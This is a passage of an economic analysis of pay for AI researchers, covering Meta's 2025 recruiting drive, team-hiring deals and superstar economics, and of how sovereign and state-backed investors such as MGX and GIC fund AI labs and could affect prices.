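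The average also leaves out most of the recent share awards. Anthropic pays many employees in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that most recipients earn over four years. These units also depend on the company going public, so Anthropic had recorded no cost for them by the end of June. It expects to record $23.7 billion over an average of 2.1 years. That adds very roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.1 million per employee, to the published figures.

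The recorded cost of a stock award depends on the share price on the day it is granted. In June 2025, Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1.7 million restricted stock units, valued at $9.3 million in its prospectus. By the end of the year they were worth $30.3 million, according to Financial Express. At the $74 listing price mentioned in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, they would be worth about $127 million. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, earned $720,250 in 2025, but in 2024 he received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30, which would be worth about $1 billion at the $74 price.

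These two are executives, but other employees hold the same kinds of awards. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more in June 2026 than it would cost to exercise them. That mostly reflects how well Anthropic has done. The value on the day of the award is a better guide to what the company was willing to bid, although it is only an estimate. For example, Amodei's restricted units were valued at $5.39 a share in the same month that Anthropic gave him options to buy shares at $2.38.

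OpenAI has not published full accounts, but its British subsidiary has to publish its own. In 2025 the subsidiary had 110 employees on average and recorded £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in shares, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). With pensions and benefits, that is an average of £2.3 million per employee, more than double the 2024 figure. Some of the 110 work in sales or public policy, so researchers probably got more than that. The subsidiary made a profit only because its American parent reimburses its costs and adds a margin, so the profit is not evidence that the pay was worthwhile.

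American visa records show pay for individual jobs, because employers must state a salary when they hire foreign specialists. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, found base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI researchers in these filings, which leave out bonuses and shares. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than twice the highest of those salaries.

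Pay surveys usually include shares, but the few highest-paid people have little reason to take part. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gives a median of about $400,000 a year for research scientists at Meta and a reported package of more than $200 million for one new recruit.

Press reports cover the largest packages but are the weakest evidence. They usually describe offers, which the candidate may have refused, and combine several years of pay and the highest possible bonus into one figure. Their sources tend to be recruiters, candidates and rival executives, who all have reasons to inflate the numbers.

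### Meta's recruiting drive

In 2025, after its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception, Meta began rebuilding its AI team. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI lab. Mark Zuckerberg contacted other recruits himself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported first-year offers above $100 million and, citing WIRED, packages of up to $300 million over four years.

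The most repeated figure came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay. Altman was trying to keep them, and the claim made anyone who stayed look loyal. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, also said he had not received one. Altman and Stone may both be partly right, since salary, shares and other bonuses could total $100 million in a year without a signing bonus.

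Altman also claimed that no one of significance had accepted Meta's offers. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) reports that several OpenAI researchers left for Meta within days. Beyer went with two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office, followed by Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, and four others.

The largest packages had different outcomes:

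- Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation model team, accepted a package reported at more than $200 million over several years. According to 이, in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, three of his colleagues followed him to Meta.
- Matt Deitke, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, received a reported $250 million over four years. The New York Times reported that he had first turned down about half that.
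- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional share performance. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in JRJ's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its Muse models and assistant. His case also shows how a refused offer can later be reported as pay. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. This is almost certainly Tulloch, who had refused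 that package.

Some recruits left much sooner, including two who went back to OpenAI within weeks, according to WIRED. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI that 宁明亮Seerning cites. The count covers ordinary researchers and may include people Meta laid off, so it doesn't show that the expensive recruits left. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years, but Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%. If a team of 100 grows to 250 in a year, at least 150 people have been there less than a year, so the median must be below one year even if nobody quits.

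Some of Meta's recruits left early, which is one sign that its bids for them were a mistake. But by September 2026 Meta had also released models that JRJ describes as competitive, which is a sign that the bids were sound. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recruits and how much from the compute Meta bought at the same time.

### Pay in 2026

OpenAI responded to the departures by raising pay. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff he was "recalibrating comp". By late 2026, the big American labs were spending far more on pay than a year earlier, mostly because they employed many more people. Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 times those of a year earlier, and it had grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300. But its staff costs fell from more than double its revenue in 2023 to about 15% of revenue in the first nine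 months of 2026, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*.

In China, the rise reached well below the top. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes these levels of annual pay, based on interviews with recruiters and employees:

| Group | Annual pay in yuan | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Leading names | 100 million or more | A few per model team |
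| Well-known researchers | 10 million or more | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Most sought-after graduates | 5 million or more | Dozens per company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million | The largest group |

One employee said that minimum pay for an ordinary researcher had doubled in a year, from about 1 million yuan to 2 million. Doctoral interns in the most important teams could earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while the average doctoral intern had earned 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier.

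ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top pay at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), a fifth of Wallstreetcn's figure for the leading names. A recruiter might never handle the largest packages, or might exaggerate them, and neither article shows which happened here.

Chinese companies also recruit in California. ByteDance's Seed team will try to beat offers from OpenAI or Anthropic by 50%, according to a person familiar with the team quoted by Rest of World and cited in World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. Many researchers still choose the American labs because of the working hours and the chance to build the most advanced models.

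### Why a small difference in skill can be worth so much

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why some professions pay enormous sums to a few people who are only slightly better than their colleagues. Ten mediocre singers cannot replace one great one, and a recording lets the great singer reach millions of listeners at little extra cost. The best performers therefore get higher prices and larger audiences.

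A simplified version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a performer of quality *q* earns *q* from each of *m* listeners, and reaching them costs *m* raised to the power *k*, where *k* is above 1. If the performer picks the most profitable audience, income is proportional to *q* raised to the power

*k* ÷ (*k* − 1).

When *k* is 2, the cost of reaching a bigger audience rises quickly, and a performer who is 10% better earns 21% more. When *k* is 1.1, the cost rises almost in proportion to the audience, and that performer earns 185% more.

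An AI researcher's value depends on the lab's compute budget, because an idea that improves training can improve every run. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a researcher makes that compute 1% more productive, the lab gets results that would otherwise have cost $10.1 billion. The researcher is then worth about $100 million a year, and proportionally less at a lab with a smaller budget. By this calculation, a package of $300 million over four years pays for itself if the researcher makes $10 billion a year of compute 0.75% more productive.

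That is the most a lab should pay, and several things can lower it, including the option of hiring someone else. If the next-best candidate would make compute 0.8% more productive, the better researcher adds only $20 million a year beyond that, so the lab should pay them at most $20 million a year more than it would pay the other candidate. Recruiter Aaron Sines estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build a large model and put it into use, according to 이. With that many candidates, a package of $75 million a year makes sense only if the best few are far better than the rest.

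An idea also loses value as it spreads. If the lab would have learned the same technique six months later from a rival's paper or a new hire, employing its inventor saves $50 million instead of $100 million. Wallstreetcn compares training knowledge to a recipe that people take with them when they change companies, and that sometimes leaks as early as the job interview.

Nobody can measure a 1% improvement in advance, and it may be hard to measure afterwards, when dozens of people have worked on the same model. Rosen's theory explains why high pay could be sensible, but a lab that overestimates a researcher's contribution can use the same calculation to justify its offer.

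### What the winning offer reveals

When several employers openly bid for one person, the price stops rising when the second-highest bidder drops out. So the winning offer is roughly what the researcher is worth to the runner-up, but only a minimum for what they are worth to the winner.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $100 million a year to Lab A, $60 million to Lab B and $25 million to Lab C. Lab A gets the researcher for just over $60 million. If Lab B had not bid, Lab A would have paid just over $25 million for the same work. A new bidder can therefore more than double a researcher's pay without anyone overbidding.

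Lab B may also bid to keep the researcher away from Lab A. If losing the researcher to Lab A would cost Lab B $30 million in customers, the price it is willing to pay rises by half to $90 million, although the value of the research has not changed. 宁明亮Seerning argues that top AI pay mostly works this way, with buyers bidding based on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Headhunters quoted in the same article give the simpler reason that one good researcher can save tens of millions of dollars on training. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Meta's reported offers cheap compared with the value that companies create.

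Bidding to deny a rival can leave every lab worse off. Suppose two labs each expect $40 million of useful work from a researcher, and each would lose $20 million if the other hired them. Both will bid up to $60 million. The winner then pays $20 million more than the work is worth, and the loser loses $20 million of business. The researcher gets the money, so most of this is a transferring bid in the terms used earlier. The labs could avoid it only by agreeing not to compete for each other's staff, which is generally illegal.

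If pay reflects expected returns from the work, it should rise with the compute that a researcher would direct, and a lab should offer about the same whoever else is bidding. If labs are paying to deny rivals, they should offer much more to someone about to join a close competitor than to an equally good researcher about to join a university. A lab that gives someone a large raise because a competitor tried to recruit them, when their work hasn't changed, is either transferring money to them or belatedly paying what they were already worth.

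OpenAI's pay rises fit this last pattern. They came right after Meta's offers, and nothing suggests that its researchers had become more productive. But the test does not show which explanation is right. Meta's entry may simply have revealed that a second lab valued the researchers highly, as Lab B does in the example, whether because of expected returns, fear of rivals or a mistake.

The test also assumes that researchers care only about money and that everyone can see the bids. Labs make offers in private, so candidates can exaggerate them. When ByteDance tries to beat an American offer by 50%, part of the extra money makes up for working conditions and less advanced models. A recruit may also have to give up unvested shares. If leaving OpenAI means forfeiting $40 million of them, a $100 million package from Meta is a raise of at most $60 million.

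The current employer also knows more about the researcher than the bidders do, like the neighbouring companies in the offshore oil auctions. It can match the offers for its best people and let others go. Altman told his staff that Meta had missed OpenAI's top people and "had to go quite far down their list". If true, Meta was suffering from the winner's curse, but Altman would have had a reason to say this even if it were false.

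### Buying the team but not the company

Labs also hire whole groups of researchers at once. In these deals, sometimes called reverse acquihires, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays the start-up for a licence or a minority stake, but the start-up continues to exist. The prices below come from press reports, except for Scale AI's.

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Price | People who moved |
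|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang and some colleagues |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and other staff, about 40 in all |

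The price per person was about $9 million for Inflection, $60 million for Windsurf and more than $80 million for Character.AI. These figures are too crude to compare, because the payments also cover technology and compensate the start-ups' investors, who would otherwise lose their money when the founders left. The buyer may also pay extra for speed, because large acquisitions in the United States need government clearance, and a full investigation can take about a year. If a team is worth $1 billion a year to the buyer and an ordinary purchase has a 40% chance of a one-year delay, avoiding the review is worth $400 million.

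Hiring a company's team instead of buying the company does not always avoid merger review. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger it could review. It cleared the deal, but the ruling made such deals less valuable, at least in Britain.

Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, offers the best chance of separating the price of people from the price of technology. OpenAI had planned to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed, and Google paid $2.4 billion to hire its leaders and license its technology. Days later, the AI company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand, customers and most of its staff, for a reported $250 million. Cognition also got the technology, because Google's licence was not exclusive. Its much lower price suggests that most of Google's payment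 was for the people it hired, or for keeping them from a rival. But Windsurf had just lost its leaders, so Cognition's price probably understates what the technology had been worth a week earlier.

According to press reports, Google's payment was split about equally between Windsurf's investors and pay for the roughly 40 people it hired. The hires' half averages about $30 million each, though the founders got much more than the rest. That average is a better measure of what Google paid its recruits than the $60 million each found by dividing the whole payment among them, but the full cost of hiring them also includes what Google paid the investors to let them leave.

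Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI is the hardest deal to interpret. Investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, so the stake would have cost about $6.8 billion at that valuation, and Meta paid $7.5 billion more. The difference could reflect Scale's growth, its data, Wang's services or Meta's hurry. The investment also made Scale less valuable, because OpenAI and Google were customers and moved to cut back their work with it once a rival owned part of it.

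Such deals may hurt ordinary employees. 宁明亮Seerning notes that their options can become worthless when the founders leave without a sale of the company. Start-up employees who expect this will probably ask for more cash, which would make hiring more expensive for young companies, possibly including some that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### Other explanations for the high figures

Labs may have underpaid researchers before. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit one another's engineers. OpenAI's power capacity grew more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, but pay for top researchers had risen by only 50% since 2022, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). If a researcher's value grows with the compute budget, pay had fallen well behind. Earlier underpayment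 would also fit the broad rise in China, where ordinary researchers and interns got large increases. But a one-time correction should end once pay has caught up, so continued rises at labs whose compute budgets had stopped growing would be evidence against this explanation.

Payment in shares makes a package hard to value. Dagens PS' *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* reports that OpenAI's employees can in practice sell their shares only in special sales, as in October 2025, when they sold about $6.6 billion worth. Anthropic's staff have had similar limits. In 2025, employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. After Anthropic's listing, eligible employees can sell 10% at once and another 35% when the annual results come out.

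If investors have overvalued a lab, its employees' shares are worth less than they seem. Suppose a lab gives a researcher $10 million in shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the company turns out to be worth half that. The researcher received $5 million, and the lab's other owners gave up $5 million. High pay in shares can therefore reflect an overvalued company, even if its managers made a reasonable bid at the valuation of the time. Meta's shares trade publicly, so its recruits can sell theirs as soon as they vest.

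A package can also cost a company less than its full value if the researcher must meet conditions to keep the money. If a $250 million package pays out evenly over four years and the researcher leaves after one, the company pays $62.5 million. That figure would be different if the contract paid more in the first year or depended on performance. Outsiders rarely see these terms, so the four-year total may be far more than a company ever pays.

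Selective reporting probably has the largest effect on public impressions. Suppose Meta made 100 offers, 95 of them worth $5 million a year and five worth $75 million. The average would be $8.5 million, but newspapers would write about the $75 million offers. Those five would cost $375 million a year in total, about 0.5% of Meta's roughly $70 billion in capital expenditure in 2025. Meta could therefore afford them even if most fail. An overpayment could also easily go unnoticed, because it would be too small to affect the company's results.

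### What universities lose

Hiring a researcher from a university increases the number of people working on frontier AI, unlike moving one from OpenAI to Meta, but some of the loss falls on the university's students and colleagues. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a sharp rise in moves from academic AI research to industry since ChatGPT launched in 2022. It cites a 2025 study of almost seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citation counts.

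This comparison changes both age and citations, so it does not show how much each matters. It also does not show that pay was the cause, since universities cannot offer the compute that many AI researchers need. A young scientist might leave for access to a cluster of 50,000 chips even at the same salary. Axios reported in 2025 that governments also have difficulty recruiting, because a good AI specialist can expect tens of millions of dollars in industry.

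A bidding lab has little reason to count these losses. If it pays a professor $2 million a year for work worth $3 million to the company, the lab profits. But if the professor's teaching and published research were worth $3.5 million a year to other people, the move leaves society $500,000 a year worse off. Losing professors could also raise future pay, because they train the doctoral students whom labs will want to hire five years later. High salaries attract more students into AI, but those students still need teachers.

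## What deal records show about state-backed investors

Governments supply some of the money that labs spend on chips and researchers. Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have bought shares in American labs, mostly through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings or oil income. China's state funds back Chinese AI and chip companies. If these investors accept lower returns than private ones, or want something other than a return, they could push up prices that everyone else has to match. Deal records allow a partial test of this because they usually give the size of a funding round, the company's valuation and the main investors' names, but rarely the amount each investor paid.

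### Who holds shares in which lab

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has the widest holdings, with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. Abu Dhabi conceived the firm in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, and it aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX, and that MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

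Tolomia (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that MGX closed a fund at $49 billion in July 2026, $4 billion above its target. Investors came from North America, Europe and Asia as well as the Gulf, so only part of the money is public.

MGX has not published what it paid for each stake, but its gain on Anthropic implies a minimum for its share of the company. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day of trading. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, so MGX must own more than 1.1% of it.

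GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds. GIC's stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, or about 1% of the company, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*. Singapore's other large state investor, Temasek, joined Anthropic's May 2026 round. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round and later received SpaceX shares in exchange.

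Chinese state funds invest mainly at home. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in 2024, and a separate AI fund followed in 2025 with 60 billion yuan. City governments also bid for companies. In March 2025 the model maker Zhipu took 1 billion yuan from state funds in Hangzhou, 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. When cities each pay to attract the same company, their bids cancel out, although these three came to only about $250 million.

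In most funding rounds, a lead investor negotiates the price and the others accept it. People often say that state-backed funds merely join rounds that others lead, but the records for 2026 are mixed:

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Leaders | State-backed investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue, with MGX and others as co-leads | GIC, MGX |
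| OpenAI, completed in March | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX among the co-leads | MGX |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, with GIC and others as co-leads | GIC, MGX, Temasek |
| OpenAI, November | $11 billion, the first part of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion before the new money | UAE investors and Coatue, according to October reports | MGX and other UAE investors |

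An investor can be called a "co-lead" of a funding round while contributing a small share of the money. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank had committed $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round by February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). MGX and the other investors therefore put in at most $12 billion combined, less than a tenth of the total.

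The stronger exception is Anthropic's February round, which GIC (2026) says it led with Coatue, an American investment firm. Anthropic (2026) announced that four private firms led the May round at a valuation of $965 billion. Excluding the $65 billion of new money, that valued the company at $900 billion, 137% more than in February. Its annualised revenue had grown from $14 billion to $47 billion in the meantime. If GIC had set the February price too high, private investors should have balked in May. The later price doesn't prove that GIC's forecast was good, but it shows that private investors were also willing to pay that much.

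### How state-backed money could raise prices

State investment lets a lab buy more chips only if it adds to private money instead of replacing it. Demand for Anthropic's stock market listing was so strong that the company enlarged it and priced the shares above the initial range, so MGX probably displaced another buyer when it bought more shares in the listing. State money may add to private money at smaller companies. James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann found in a 2015 study of venture capital in many countries that companies with both government-sponsored and private investors raised more than companies with private investors alone. Markets with more government-sponsored money also had more venture capital in total. But these findings may not apply to OpenAI, which has far less trouble finding capital than a typical start-up does.

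State funds might also accept a lower return. Suppose everyone expects a lab to be worth $2 trillion in five years. An investor who requires 15% a year will value it today at $2 trillion ÷ 1.15⁵, or $994 billion. An investor who accepts 10% will value it at $1.24 trillion, a quarter more, without being any more optimistic about AI. If state funds accept lower returns, deal records would show them buying at prices that private investors refuse. The records would not reveal this in a round filled mostly by private investors, because everyone in a round normally pays the same price per share.

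Sovereign funds don't always accept low returns. When Citigroup needed capital in November 2007, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority charged it 11% a year on $7.5 billion until the investment converted into shares. The fund still lost most of its money, because it had agreed to take the shares at more than $30 each and they were trading below $5 when the conversion began in 2010. Because the fund required a high return but got its forecast wrong, the deal is a better example of a mistaken bid than of cheap state capital.

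Governments may have goals other than profit, such as access to chips, local data centres or political influence. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031. In 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years while seeking American permission to import advanced chips. Anthropic's listing came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*).

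Such goals can justify a price that looks too high. Suppose a fund pays $5 billion for shares in a lab valued at $1.25 trillion, although it thinks the lab is worth only $1.1 trillion. It overpays by $600 million. If the investment also brings a data centre that is worth more than $600 million to the country, the government has made a good deal. A contract signed at about the same time as the investment is a sign of such an arrangement. But Amazon also invests in labs that rent its chips, so a side deal alone is not enough to distinguish a government's motives from a supplier's.

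MGX also profits from high data center rents. With BlackRock and other partners, it bought Aligned Data Centers for roughly $40 billion, and it is developing a campus in France of up to 3 gigawatts. If the labs it part-owns overpay for space and power, some of the excess goes to landlords in which MGX also has a share. MGX therefore has less reason than an ordinary lab investor to worry about bids that transfer money from labs to their suppliers.

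The last possibility is that governments tolerate losses for longer. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" in the late 1970s to describe the position of state-owned firms that could count on the government to cover their losses. Their managers kept asking for more materials and workers whatever the cost, and shortages became permanent.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 how sensible decisions can produce this result. Suppose a fund has put $10 billion into a data-centre company whose project goes badly. The project is worth nothing unfinished, but another $4 billion would finish it and make it worth $5 billion. The fund is better off paying, because that cuts its loss from $10 billion to $9 billion. But a company that expects such a rescue has less reason to avoid bad projects. A large private investor can have the same problem. Many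 small lenders are less likely to, because they find it hard to organise a rescue.

In deal data, a soft budget constraint would appear as new state money after bad results, on terms that private investors decline. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked Chinese chip group, is a partial example. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and a group of largely state-backed investors then took it over for 60 billion yuan. MGX has also bought OpenAI shares repeatedly, and Gulf News counts the March round as its fifth follow-on investment. Those purchases look quite different because OpenAI's valuation had been rising and private investors were buying too.

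Aroko, an advisory firm, argues that investors who require no minimum return can sustain an overbuild long after private investors would have stopped. It notes that Gulf funds kept investing after drone strikes on data centres in the region. This shows that the funds tolerate political risk, but not that they would put more money into a failing company.

Other evidence goes against Aroko's argument. Saudi Arabia's PIF says it dropped a $100 billion plan to manufacture chips and electronics. In late 2018, press reports said that PIF and Mubadala, the largest outside investors in SoftBank's Vision Fund, objected to a plan to put about $16 billion more into the office-rental company WeWork. SoftBank invested $2 billion instead. In this case the state-backed investors were more cautious than SoftBank, and WeWork later went bankrupt. MGX also has outside investors, who expect a return.

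### OpenAI's autumn round

State-backed investors probably came closest to setting a lab's price in autumn 2026. OpenAI wanted up to $30 billion at a price it had chosen itself and approached UAE funds and the asset manager BlackRock, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion in some reports. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors objected and OpenAI lowered the figure to $1.25 trillion in October. OpenAI then cut the round by at least a third.

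TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reports that a group of UAE investors including MGX was likely to be the largest participant in OpenAI's new funding round and had promised billions of dollars. SoftBank and Coatue were discussing only hundreds of millions each, although earlier reports had described Coatue as a co-leader. The News' *OpenAI gets massive funding*, citing Reuters, names MGX and SoftBank as participants in the first $11 billion.

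An investor that supplies only part of a round can raise the valuation substantially. Suppose OpenAI wants to sell $20 billion of shares. Private investors would buy only $14 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but the full $20 billion at $1.1 trillion. If a state fund buys the remaining $6 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, the valuation is $150 billion higher than it would have been without the fund.

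OpenAI gains much less than $150 billion from the higher valuation. It would give the new investors 1.79% of the company at the lower valuation and 1.57% at the higher one. The difference is worth about $2.4 billion, or about 0.4% of the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI has told investors its compute budget will total by 2030.

The effect on researcher pay could be larger. Labs pay their staff mostly in shares, and the same number of shares is worth 14% more on paper at a valuation of $1.25 trillion than at $1.1 trillion. A rival whose valuation had not risen would have to give up a larger stake in itself to match the offer. If the valuation is too high, the researcher bears part of the cost, since the shares will turn out to be worth less.

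The record of the round does not suggest that UAE investors would pay any price, since OpenAI was already talking to them when it had to abandon a $1.4 trillion valuation. The fund manager T. Rowe Price and Coatue also bought at $1.25 trillion. The records don't show whether they would have done so without the UAE money, which may have reassured them that OpenAI could complete the round. Aroko suggests watching for a lab that fails to complete a round without state money, which it would treat as a sign of distress. OpenAI's smaller, cheaper round is the nearest any American lab has come to that.

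The side deals fit the idea that the UAE wanted more than a return. Dina reports that OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE. About a week before the first money arrived, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to help run its oil business, with computing infrastructure in the UAE. The companies have not published the price. If ADNOC pays much more than another oil company would, part of OpenAI's revenue is effectively investment.

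### How much the sums could move chip prices

MGX would need to invest up to $10 billion a year to reach its long-term target of $100 billion in assets, according to Tolomia. That is 1.3% of the roughly $760 billion in capital expenditure that the forecasts used by Wachter and Wachter imply for the five largest American technology companies in 2026. Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI is larger than MGX's whole fund.

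The formula from the first section gives the effect on price. Suppose all $10 billion goes to compute and no private investor would have supplied it. Demand then rises by 1.3%. If the elasticity of demand is 0.4 and supply is nearly fixed, with an elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by about 2.6%. If supply is more flexible, with an elasticity of 1.6, the price rises by less than 0.7%. H100 rents rose by about a third between January and October 2026, so MGX's money could explain only a small part of the increase, even under assumptions chosen to make its effect look large.

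A lab can sign compute contracts worth more than the capital it has raised, though. When Anthropic first filed for its listing, it had raised $141 billion and had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, nearly six times as much, according to thezvi. If each dollar from MGX supported six dollars of contracts paid off over six years, an extra $10 billion of investment every year would add $10 billion to spending in the first year and $30 billion in the third. Against the same $760 billion, the $30 billion increase would raise prices by roughly 8% if supply were nearly fixed.

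MGX is only one state-backed investor, and nobody has published a total for all state-backed money in AI. Adding up the headline figures would overstate it, because much of MGX's fund comes from private investors and BlackRock's group paid part of the $40 billion for Aligned. That purchase also included existing data centres as well as room to expand, and buying existing data centres does not in itself add to demand for chips.

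State-backed money matters more for individual companies. Humain supplied 15% of xAI's $20 billion round, and the UAE group may supply a larger share of OpenAI's autumn round, but GIC's $4.5 billion is about 3% of what Anthropic had raised before its listing.

### What studies of sovereign funds found

Economists have studied whether sovereign funds invest differently from private investors, though mostly in ordinary companies and before the AI boom. Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar (2013) examined 2,662 direct investments that 29 sovereign funds made between 1984 and 2007. They compared funds that involved politicians in decisions with funds that used outside managers. They measured how expensive an industry was by its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by profit per share.

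Funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home. They also bought into more expensive industries, whose price-earnings ratios fell over the following year. Funds with outside managers chose cheaper industries, whose ratios rose. Across all the funds, ratios tended to fall after investments at home and rise after investments abroad. Because these ratios are industry averages, they are more direct evidence of poor timing than of a fund overpaying for a particular company.

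MGX's chairman is a senior member of Abu Dhabi's government, which puts it closer to the first group. But its shares in Anthropic and OpenAI are foreign investments, made alongside professional private investors. If the old pattern holds, MGX is more likely to overpay for data centres in the UAE than for shares in American labs.

Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson (2015) compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial investors between 1980 and 2012. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they found that share prices rose when sovereign funds bought, but by less than when private investors did. They call this gap the sovereign wealth fund discount. Over the next three years, the companies that sovereign funds bought into also had weaker sales growth and lower profits relative to their assets.

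The discount was larger when a fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that political influence lowers a company's value. Aroko reports that no frontier lab has given a state investor a board seat, and the known state-backed stakes in Anthropic are around 1%. The finding is therefore much less relevant to GIC's 1% stake than it would be if a state fund bought 10% of a lab.

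A smaller rise in the share price does not mean that the sovereign fund paid too much. Shareholders may expect a private investor to push for higher profits and a government fund to stay passive, so the fund could have paid a fair price for a company it did nothing to improve.

In China, well-run firms often avoid government money. In a field experiment published in 2024, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked fund managers at Chinese investment firms to rate invented profiles of potential investors. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because they knew their ratings would help match them with real investors. On average, private firms disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most, mainly because they feared political interference.

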